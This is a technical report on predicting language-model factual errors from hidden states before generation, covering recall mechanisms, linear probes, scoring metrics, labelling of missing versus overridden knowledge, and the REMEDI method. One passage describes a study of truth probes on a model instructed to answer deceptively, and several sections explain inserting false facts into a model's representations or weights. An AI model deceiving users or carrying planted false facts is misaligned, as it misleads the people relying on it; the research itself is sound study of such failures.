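# Detecting missing or overridden knowledge in language models before they generate text

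## The two failures and where they show inside a model

A large language model is a program that continues text. During training, it learns facts from a very large body of writing and stores them in its numerical weights, so it can answer questions without looking anything up. Its wrong answers, which researchers call hallucinations, read as smoothly as its right ones. Several groups have tried to predict hallucinations from the model's internal computation before it writes a word.

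A language model can make a factual error because it never learned the fact or because what it learned in training overrides what the prompt says. This report calls the first failure missing knowledge. The model's representations of the subject and the question do not encode the correct answer, so the model invents one. For example, a model that learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*). The second failure is context override, in which the model answers from its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever its weights hold from training, although the prompt states something else. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) describes a model that receives a sentence about Anita's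 law office and goes on to call Anita a nurse. A retrieved document might supply Johnston's missing birthplace, but the information about Anita's law office was already in the prompt.

One way to catch such errors is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. In an example from *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024), a model that has learned the capital of France will answer Paris every time, while one that has not may answer Naples, Rome, Berlin. Semantic entropy measures this variation by grouping the sampled answers by meaning and scoring how widely they are spread across the groups. Methods of this kind usually need 5 to 10 answers per question, which multiplies the computation required. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) cut the number of samples by 41% on average, but its method still generates several answers per question.

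Detecting a failure before the model writes its first word avoids the computation that sampling requires. It also leaves no text to retract, and the system can still look something up or decline to answer. However, in tests by Kossen and colleagues, detectors that read the model's internal state once were less accurate than the compute-intensive sampling methods.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

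Before a model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, receives "Napoleon" as the three tokens N, ap and oleon (Gottesman and Geva, 2024, *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often a few thousand long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), has 28 layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, though many papers call it a "representation" or "activation". A ten-token prompt therefore gives GPT-J 280 hidden states, and a detector's designer has to choose which of them to use.

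Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms each position on its own. The layer adds both results to what was already there:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the hidden states at "Music" therefore cannot reflect the words "is owned by". The first position with access to the whole of Napoleon's name is the last subject token, "oleon". Only the last prompt token has access to the whole prompt. The model converts that token's final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the first token of the answer.

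Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025) explain in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* that generation has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first output token, and it then adds one token at a time in decode. Every hidden state that a detector needs for an early warning exists by the end of prefill. The model has to run prefill anyway, so reading one of these states adds almost no computation.

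### How a model recalls a fact

The most influential account of factual recall is *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023). Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J on about 1,200 short prompts each. Every prompt named a subject (such as Beats Music) and a relation (ownership) and left the model to supply the attribute (Apple). They used only prompts that the model completed correctly, then disabled parts of the computation to see which ones the answer depended on.

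Recall starts at the last subject token. Its vector initially encodes little more than a word fragment, and the early layers add properties of the entity. Geva and colleagues observed this by treating intermediate hidden states as final ones and listing the tokens they would make most likely. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2, the list includes Marvel, Ultron and Stark. They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off the MLPs in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

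The earliest place a detector can measure is the hidden state at the end of an entity's name. If that state holds few of the entity's properties, the model probably has little to recall about the entity, whatever the question is.

This enrichment affects the answer only once it reaches the last prompt token, and only attention can carry it there. Geva and colleagues blocked that attention over several neighbouring layers at a time. When they cut the last prompt token off from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the remaining words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers, so the relation seems to arrive before the information about the subject. The attention from the last prompt token to the subject is therefore also worth measuring.

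The model must then select one attribute from many candidates. On average, the attribute it eventually gave ranked only about 1,000th among the tokens that Geva and colleagues could read from the subject's hidden state. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one layer's attention output at the last prompt token had the eventual answer as its top token. The same was true of MLP outputs in 31.3% of prompts. Cheang and colleagues summarise the sequence as enrichment in the early layers, transport by attention in the middle layers and extraction in the upper layers. This is a fair simplification, but the last two steps overlap in the original experiments because attention does much of the extracting while it moves the information. By the end, the hidden state at the last prompt token reflects the entity, the question and anything else in the prompt, so it is the natural place to predict whether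 this particular answer will be right.

This account seems to carry over only partly to newer models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In GPT and LLaMA models, early MLPs contributed most at the last subject token, as the account predicts. In Qwen-based models, the early attention layers contributed more, although one intervention on those layers barely changed the result. The researchers attributed this to the method and switched to a stronger one. The difference between models may not matter much for a detector that reads the hidden state, because the hidden state sums the attention and MLP outputs and so contains the information whichever part wrote it. A detector that reads only MLP outputs might miss information written by attention.

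Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. Cheang and colleagues ran similar interventions on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B and included prompts that the models answered incorrectly. Correct answers depended heavily on the subject's hidden states, on the attention from the last token and on the last token's own state. Invented answers like the Brenda Johnston example depended on them much less, and a detector of missing knowledge uses this difference.

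In context override, a fact stated in the prompt can reach the same hidden states as a stored fact, provided it comes before the position being examined. If the prompt mentions the law office and then continues "Anita has the occupation of", attention can carry information from the first sentence to the second "Anita". A detector can check whether the hidden state there encodes that she is a lawyer.

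### Linear probes

A linear probe is the usual tool for reading a hidden state, and it does not change the model. It multiplies each number in the hidden state's vector by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a score, often between 0 and 1. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term "probe" in work on image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

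To build a probe for wrong answers, a researcher runs the model on, say, 1,000 questions and saves one hidden state for each question before the model answers. The researcher then marks each answer right or wrong and fits the probe's weights so that its scores match the marks as closely as possible. The fitted probe uses only the hidden state, so it can score a new question before the model answers it.

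A good fit on those 1,000 questions means very little, because a linear probe with 4,000 adjustable weights can almost always separate 1,000 examples perfectly, even if someone assigned the marks by tossing a coin. The probe has to be tested on examples that were not used to fit it. Gottesman and Geva, for instance, put 65% of their entities in a training set, 15% in a development set and 20% in a test set, with no entity in more than one. The development (or validation) set is for choices such as which layer to read. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also uses validation data to choose its probes' settings, then evaluates the probes once on the test set.

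More complicated probes can memorise. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which non-linear probes learned deliberately scrambled labels well, while linear probes generally did worse, as one would hope. The extra complexity also often helps little. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, small neural networks gave marginal or no improvement over linear probes at predicting success under standard decoding, though they recovered some lost accuracy on certain tasks when a model reasoned at length first.

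Belinkov also stresses that a successful probe establishes a correlation. It shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. This is acceptable for a warning system unless the probe is detecting something incidental, such as the length of the prompt.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 of them wrong. Beforehand, a detector flagged 40 of the 100 as likely errors.

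| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer was wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Answer was right | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The detector is correct on 78 questions, only 8 more than a detector that never flags anything would be.

F1 concentrates on the errors. It combines precision, the share of flags that were justified (24 of 40, or 0.60), with recall, the share of errors that the detector caught (24 of 30, or 0.80). F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either is low:

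F1 = (2 × 24) / (2 × 24 + 16 + 6) = 0.69

This formula leaves out the 54 correct answers that the detector rightly did not flag. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, object to F1 partly for this reason, and also because its value depends on which class is called positive. The same table would give an F1 of 0.83 if the task were to detect correct answers instead of wrong ones.

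They recommend the φ coefficient, also known as the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four cells. It multiplies the two kinds of correct call, subtracts the product of the two kinds of mistake, and divides by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

φ = (24 × 54 − 16 × 6) / √(40 × 60 × 30 × 70) = 0.53

A perfect detector has a φ of 1, and guessing averages 0 whatever the model's error rate. The F1 score from guessing depends on the error rate. If the model got 70 of the 100 questions wrong, flagging every question would give an F1 of 0.82 but a φ of 0. As a control, Hernandez and colleagues applied their detection method to a GPT-J with random weights, which has learned nothing. The method's F1 was 0.54, higher than on the trained model, but its φ was 0.09.

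Both measures need a yes-or-no flag, but most detectors produce a risk score, so someone has to choose the score that triggers a warning. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this choice by covering every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every failure scores higher than every success. The table gives 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one failure and one success. If we use only the flags as scores, the failure scores higher in 24 × 54 = 1,296 pairs and ties in 708, so the AUROC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or 0.79.

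Chicco and Jurman (2023) point out in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* that AUROC leaves out precision. This matters when failures are rare. If the same detector runs on 1,000 questions of which the model gets only 30 wrong, it still catches 24 of the errors. At the same false-alarm rate, it also flags about 222 correct answers, so only about one warning in ten is justified. The AUROC is still 0.79, but φ drops to 0.23.

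A probe's score also needs a baseline for comparison. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a linear probe on the last prompt token predicted whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests, with an average AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so part of the probe's performance can be achieved by counting tokens.

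Cheang and colleagues probed the three places that the recall account suggests, and tested how well each probe separated correct answers from invented ones of the Brenda Johnston kind. In LLaMA-3-8B, the AUROC was 0.91 at the last subject token, 0.92 for the attention from the last prompt token to the subject, and 0.93 at the last prompt token itself. In Mistral-7B, the corresponding values were 0.81, 0.87 and 0.92. All the probes did far worse on wrong answers that the model produced by recalling something it strongly links with the subject.

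## Establishing whether knowledge is missing, unused or overridden

Researchers can train or evaluate a detector only on failures whose cause they already know, and they cannot tell the cause from a wrong answer alone. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The model's most likely answer was BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, but the Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses.

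The model may never have learned who makes the bus (missing knowledge), or it may encode the right answer but fail to produce it (unused knowledge). If the prompt had included a document about Volvo Buses, context override could also be the cause. An unused fact, unlike a missing one, may need only a better prompt or some reasoning before the answer, rather than a retrieved document.

### Repeated closed-book questions

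In a closed-book test, the model gets the question without any documents, so a right answer must come from its weights or a lucky guess. A single attempt is weak evidence because the answer can change with the prompt and the randomness of sampling. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) introduced SliCK, which asks each question under many few-shot prompts (prompts that open with a few solved examples). It uses both greedy answers, for which the model always picks the most probable next token, and randomly sampled ones. A fact is highly known if the greedy answer is right under every prompt, and maybe known if it is right under only some. If only sampled answers are right, the fact is weakly known, and if no answer is right, it is unknown.

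*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) applied SliCK with 20 prompts per question. It classed 46.6% of facts as highly known, 32.4% as maybe known, 5.3% as weakly known and 15.8% as unknown. A test with one prompt could therefore have produced either a correct or an incorrect answer for almost a third of the facts.

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They labelled the knowledge as missing if no attempt contained the right answer, and as known if all six did. They excluded the questions that fell in between, about 5% of the total. The labels were fairly stable. When the researchers varied the number of attempts, the randomness, the answer length and the solved examples, pairs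 of settings agreed on an average of 92% to 94% of questions. Agreement dropped to about 80% when the prompt had no solved examples.

The researchers then asked the known questions again under altered prompts. Mistral-7B placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean under the ordinary prompt, but in the Pacific when the prompt also asked for accurate answers. Across four kinds of altered prompt, the models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong, most often when the prompt contained wrong answers to other questions. These errors are cases of unused knowledge. Adding an instruction to be factual whatever the problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of them, but at most 3.2% of the errors attributed to missing knowledge. This is good evidence that the two labels mark a real difference.

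Labels made for one model do not suit another, because models differ in what they know and in which known facts they get wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap between two models' knowledge as the number of questions both knew divided by the number at least one knew. This overlap was about 0.8 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.6 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. For questions that models got wrong despite knowing the answer, the overlap was only 0.1 to 0.36.

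Under this six-attempt test, the Volvo question would almost certainly count as missing knowledge. Gemma-2-9B gives BMW a probability of 0.761 and Volvo, an acceptable answer, a probability of 0.012. The greedy answer is therefore BMW, and five samples drawn at those probabilities would include Volvo about 6% of the time.

### Facts that a model encodes but does not produce

A model can fail every closed-book attempt and still encode the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested for this by recreating the conditions in which a model probably learned each fact. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, then had it either continue the text or answer a direct question. They counted a fact as encoded if more than half of the eight attempts at either task were right, excluding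 any that could not be graded.

A fact counted as known only if the model passed a harder test without being given the article text. The model had to answer four questions correctly under the same majority rule, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. For example, one question might be where Oasis played its first gig, and its reverse would be which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

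GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Google's open Gemma 3 models did not encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Missing knowledge is common in the small open models that most detection studies use and rare in the largest models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. The article text may have helped the models guess, although the researchers filtered out facts that seemed easy to guess.

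Paraphrasing the questions made no significant difference in this study, but reversing them did. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. A closed-book test with paraphrased but no reversed questions may therefore overestimate how accessible a fact is.

Gekhman and colleagues looked for unused knowledge inside the model instead. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, given some method of scoring candidate answers:

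K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

K is much like an AUROC for a single question, except that ties get no credit. Some scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying that a proposed answer is correct. Another method applies a linear probe to the model's hidden state after it has processed the question and a candidate answer. If the probe gives a clearly higher K than every output-based method, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

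For the Volvo question, the candidates scored as follows in Gemma-2-9B:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
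| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Volvo has a higher generation probability than three of the wrong answers, and Volvo Buses has a higher one than none of them, so K is 3/8. The probe scores the right answer above the wrong one in all eight pairs. By this measure, the model encodes who makes the bus, and the error that looked like missing knowledge is a case of unused knowledge.

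The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based method. The 40% is a relative difference in ranking scores, so it does not mean that 40% of facts are hidden. The gap ranged from 14% in Llama-3-8B to 57% in Gemma-2-9B.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the reference answer to the candidates whenever the model had not generated it. For 7.2% of all questions, the model had produced no right answer, but the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. Labelling knowledge as missing whenever every sampled answer is wrong would therefore be a mistake for about one in eight of those questions.

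These results depend on what the probe learned. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on separate questions, all of which the model could answer, and paired each right answer with a wrong one to the same question. If they had included questions that the model could not answer, the probe might have learned to recognise answerable questions instead of telling right answers from wrong ones. The right answers in training were also the model's own top choices, so the probe might have learned only to favour likely answers. Such a probe would have given low ranks to the reference answers that the model never generated.

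The probe needs a candidate answer to score, so it cannot predict an error before generation. But it can help label the examples researchers use to train and test an early detector.

### Facts lost in choosing or comparing

A multiple-choice question includes the right answer, so the model does not have to recall it unaided. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a linear probe to predict the correct option from the model's hidden state just before it chose. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 56.7% of the time and the probe 76.3%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 58.8% and 80.1%. But on four of the five benchmarks that mainly test knowledge, the accuracy of the probe and the model differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

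Unused knowledge may not explain all of the large gaps. The widest, 29.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, was on questions about age from BBQ, a test of social bias. "Undetermined" is the right answer to about half of the BBQ questions, but the model chose it only 13% to 27% of the time. The researchers trained the probe on the benchmark's answers, so it could gain accuracy just by learning that this option is often right.

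The small gaps on knowledge tests are compatible with hidden knowledge, because seeing the answer may remove the need to recall it. Calderon and colleagues found that models did at least about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when both were multiple-choice. The models had more trouble with reverse questions only when they had to produce the answer themselves.

A model can state each fact it needs and still fail to combine them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds a fact that rules one of them out, and asks which scientist it describes. In a simplified example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" must be Enrico Fermi, not Albert Einstein. The researchers also asked two supporting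 questions separately, to check whether the model knew the fact that rules out the wrong scientist and whether it knew that the right scientist fits.

| Model | Wrong on the combined question | Wrong when both supporting answers were right | Share of errors with both supporting answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
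| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |

Across all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models got both supporting questions wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors. Missing knowledge still raised the risk of error. Claude's error rate was 39.7% when at least one supporting answer was wrong, about twice its rate when both were right. More reasoning cut the overall error rate to 6.2% for Claude, but only to 10.3% for GPT-5.2. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations made no errors. Some right answers to the supporting questions may have been guesses. Gemini's low error rate should also be treated with caution, because Gemini helped write the questions. The researchers attribute the failures to strong learned associations that override the deciding fact.

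These errors are also hard to detect. On Llama-3.1-8B, three detectors that use internal representations reached AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.66. On the questions where the model knew both supporting facts, they reached 0.57 to 0.73.

### Constructing cases of context override

To show that stored knowledge has overridden the prompt, researchers have to know what the model would have answered without the prompt's information. The usual construction has four steps:

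1. Ask the question closed-book and record the answer. To "Who did US fight in world war 1?", the model replies Germany.
2. Keep the question only if the model knows the answer.
3. Take a passage that contains the answer and replace every mention of it, so that the United States now declares war on Taiwan in 1917.
4. Give the model the altered passage with the question, and record whether it answers Germany, Taiwan or something else.

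The example comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their software finds questions in Natural Questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location, and swaps in another answer of the same type from the dataset. Later researchers call the result NQ-Swap. To summarise the outcomes, Longpre and colleagues use a memorisation ratio:

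memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 0.29. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, although they are also errors.

Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage. A model can find those answers in the passage, so a correct answer does not prove that it already knew the fact. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, first asked the questions closed-book, without the passage. They then sorted the conflicting cases by whether the model repeated its closed-book answer or gave the one in the passage.

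CounterFact is the other common source of contradictions. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced it to test methods that edit a model's weights to insert a false fact, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine" (Curie was a physicist). Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true attribute with a false one and includes rephrased prompts and prompts about other subjects that share the true attribute. To study override, a researcher can put the false statement in the prompt instead of editing the weights.

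CounterFact still needs a knowledge check for each model. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false attribute a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of the records tested, and GPT-J did so in 16.3%. In those cases the false statement does not contradict what the model would have said. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) filtered ParaRel, the collection of facts from which CounterFact derives, and kept a fact only if GPT-2 XL ranked the true answer first. This left 5,327 of the original 27,610 facts, about a fifth. It then paired each one with the four alternatives of the same category to which the model gave the lowest probability, producing 21,308 false statements.

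An override label records whether the model's answer followed the passage or its stored knowledge, regardless of which is true. Germany is the right answer to the World War I question, so a model that ignores the altered passage answers correctly but still counts as a failure. If a passage named Volvo Buses as the maker and Gemma-2-9B still answered BMW, the answer would be both an override and false. This case matters most to someone using retrieved documents, but a filter that keeps only questions with correct closed-book answers would discard it.

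The instruction in the prompt also affects how often override occurs. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, altered a year in biographies of famous people and had Qwen2.5-7B split each text into claims. The model restored the original year in 108 of the 170 claims that contained either year when told to correct errors from its own knowledge, and in 4 of 186 when given a neutral instruction. Restoring the year is hardly a failure when the instruction asks for it, so the prompts in a dataset of overrides should clearly tell the model to follow the passage.

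Both versions of each NQ-Swap question, one with a contradicting passage and one without, must also go into the same split. When Yen divided the examples at random, a probe at layer 8 scored 24% on the test set, far below chance, because it had trained on near-copies of the test examples that had the opposite label. Its accuracy was 56% when the pairs stayed together.

### How labelling choices distort the results

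A single greedy answer takes little compute to collect, but it doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from unused knowledge. More samples help to separate the two but also give the model more chances to guess correctly. If a model that doesn't know a fact guesses it correctly 10% of the time, six attempts will include at least one right answer 47% of the time, and 1,000 attempts almost certainly will. Gekhman and colleagues therefore chose relations with many possible answers, such as spouses, and avoided capitals, of which there are only about 200. Requiring most or all attempts to succeed also guards against lucky guesses.

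Exact string matching can mark right answers as wrong. For example, it would reject "Volvo" when the reference answer is "Volvo Buses". Gekhman and colleagues estimated that it found only 19% of the right answers about spouses and manufacturers, 35% of those about authors and 40% of those about record labels. They used a second language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to judge each answer against the reference. This method found virtually all the right answers, and 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were right. A detector trained on exact-match labels could learn to flag right answers as errors when their wording differs from the reference.

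Automatic judges can also miss overrides. Yen used a model that checks whether one text contradicts another, and it labelled only 55 of the 108 claims with a restored year as overrides. A text search for the original year found all 108. String matching works well for years because they have one standard form, whereas a company's name may have several.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count refusals as errors. Gekhman and colleagues allowed Llama and Mistral to reply "None", but for spouse questions they instructed the judge to mark any reply that does not name a person as incorrect. Calderon and colleagues excluded unattempted answers from the calculation. Such answers and partly correct ones together made up less than 5% of responses in their study, so the choice barely affected their results. The choice matters more when a model often refuses. If a model gives 50 right answers,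 20 wrong ones and 30 refusals, its error rate is 50% when refusals count as errors and 29% when they are excluded. Counting them would also make refusals most of the "errors" in a detector's training data, so the detector could score well by predicting when the model will refuse.

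## Testing for one particular fact in an entity's representation

The most specific kind of detector checks an entity's hidden state for one particular fact. For example, before a model completes "To cross London Bridge, one should travel to", the detector measures how strongly the hidden state at "Bridge" encodes "is located in London". If the state encodes a competing attribute more strongly, such as "is located in Arizona" (where another London Bridge stands), the detector predicts an error. Hernandez and colleagues call their version REMEDI, short for representation mediation. They designed it to edit hidden states, then used the learned edits to predict errors.

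### Information that a model encodes but does not use

The most straightforward test is a probe trained on entities with known attributes. Belinkov warns that a successful probe shows only that a fact can be decoded from the hidden state, not that the model causally uses it. A model causally uses a fact if changing or removing it in the hidden state changes the output. An error detector needs information that the model causally uses, because a fact that never affects the answer cannot make it right.

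In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B, which they told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of simpler features, to compare the features that the probe weights most with those to which the model's choice between "True" and "False" is most sensitive. Only 12 of the top 100 features were the same.

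Deleting shared features changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features the researchers deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and deleting random features changed 1%. When the researchers ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the shared features still had the larger effect, but the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, and its size is uncertain.

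Probes can also miss information that affects a model's predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in other hidden states for the objects' tokens changed the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count from those tokens. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' tokens, but such swaps no longer affected the prediction.

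REMEDI deals with this problem by training on the model's output. It learns what to add to a hidden state to make the model write as if a fact were true, rather than learning to recognise the fact in the state.

### Learning to insert a fact

Suppose the prompt is "John went to work at" and the attribute is "plays the oboe". REMEDI takes John's hidden state at one layer, h_entity, and replaces it with an edited state, z:

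z = h_entity + W h_attr + b

Here h_attr is a vector for the attribute, which Hernandez and colleagues obtain by running the model on the attribute's text and averaging the hidden states of its tokens. The matrix W and the vector b convert h_attr into a change that influences what the model writes about the entity. Training leaves the language model's weights fixed and adjusts only W and b, which all the entities and attributes in a dataset share.

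Each training example contains a prompt, the entity's position in it, the attribute as text, and a target. The target is a continuation that should become likely if the attribute is true, such as "the concert hall" for an oboist. For well-known entities, the example also includes the answer that the model would otherwise prefer. The training data does not need to record which questions the model gets wrong.

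Training minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_tgt + λ₁ L_prior + λ₂ L_KL

L_tgt = −log p(target, given the prompt and z)

L_prior = log p(old answer, given the prompt and z)

L_KL = sum of D_KL(predictions after the edit ‖ predictions before it)

The first term falls as the target becomes more probable. If an edit raises the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, L_tgt drops from 4.6 to 0.7. The second term falls as the old answer becomes less probable, which matters for an entity like London Bridge that the model strongly associates with one place.

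The third term penalises changes to the model's predictions at the tokens between the entity and the answer. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Without this term, training could produce an edit that makes the model output the target everywhere. The researchers set the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to 1 and 10 for CounterFact, the collection of paired true and false attributes. They set λ₁ to 0 for generic people like John, about whom the model should have no prior belief.

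### What the edits do to the output

The Anita example comes from a test of whether GPT-J can work out someone's occupation from a sentence of biography. Hernandez and colleagues took the second sentence of real biographies, because the first often states the job, and shortened each person's name to the first name. They then added a prompt such as "Anita has the occupation of" and checked which of 28 occupations the model ranked first.

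GPT-J was right on 55% of 5,000 test examples, and on 71% after a REMEDI edit to the model's hidden state for the person. The edit used only the biographical sentence already in the prompt, so it gave the model no new information. In one case, the sentence described Emily as a specialist in paediatric trauma and limb reconstruction. The unedited model called her a physical therapist, and the edited one called her a surgeon.

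REMEDI also worked when the prompt omitted the biography and only the edit supplied it, raising accuracy from 5%, near chance, to 66%. With the biography in the prompt, the gains were much smaller in the two other models tested. Llama-2-13b rose from 71% to 72% and GPT-2 XL from 7.9% to 8.4%. Without the biography in the prompt, the same edits raised Llama-2-13b from 4% to 64% and GPT-2 XL from 1% to 27%.

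On CounterFact, the researchers inserted false facts about well-known entities. Stating the false fact at the start of the prompt made GPT-J assign it a higher probability than the true one in 80.2% of records, while a REMEDI edit did so in 98.2%. The edits never changed predictions about similar entities, because each edit applies to one hidden state during one run. ROME, which edits the model's weights, changed them about 21% of the time.

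REMEDI's edits can change more than the intended fact. After an edit to make Wiener schnitzel come from Japan, GPT-J described it as a Japanese anime series. Hernandez and colleagues measured how similar the model's descriptions of an entity were before and after the change. Similarity was 24.8 for REMEDI and 40.5 when the prompt stated the false fact instead. On CounterFact, the vectors REMEDI adds are also much larger than the hidden states they modify. An edit that makes the model give an answer therefore may not resemble how the model normally stores that fact.

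Editing a representation to add one attribute also makes related attributes more likely. In a separate experiment on common nouns, adding "made of metal" to the representation of an olive raised the probability of "shiny". The probability of features that usually accompany the inserted one rose by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 when the prompt stated the new feature. A detector for "is a composer" might therefore respond mistakenly to a person's other musical associations, even if the model does not encode that the person composed anything.

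### Turning the editor into a detector

To get a detector, Hernandez and colleagues keep the part of the edit that depends on the attribute:

d_attr = W h_attr + b

Adding this vector, d_attr, to an entity's hidden state, h_entity, makes the model write as if the attribute were true. If the unedited state already points in a similar direction to the vector, the model should give the right answer without the edit. The dot product h_entity · d_attr measures this alignment by multiplying the vectors' corresponding entries and adding the results.

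A single dot product is hard to interpret because there is no obvious value at which a fact counts as present. REMEDI therefore computes a second direction, d_dist, for a distractor attribute and predicts an error if

h_entity · d_dist > h_entity · d_attr

This invented example uses hidden states of only three numbers. Let h_entity be (1.0, 0.5, −0.2), let d_attr for "is located in London" be (0.4, 0.6, 0.1), and let d_dist for "is located in Arizona" be (0.7, 0.1, −0.3).

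h_entity · d_attr = (1.0 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.6) + (−0.2 × 0.1) = 0.68

h_entity · d_dist = (1.0 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.1) + (−0.2 × −0.3) = 0.81

The distractor scores higher, so REMEDI predicts that the model will get the bridge's location wrong.

Both directions contain the same b, so it cancels when the test compares them. The test is equivalent to checking whether h_entity · W(h_dist − h_attr) is above zero, where h_dist is the averaged hidden state of the distractor's text. It depends only on how the two attributes differ, so the choice of distractor can change the result. If the detector compares London with Arizona, it may miss that the model is about to answer Edinburgh.

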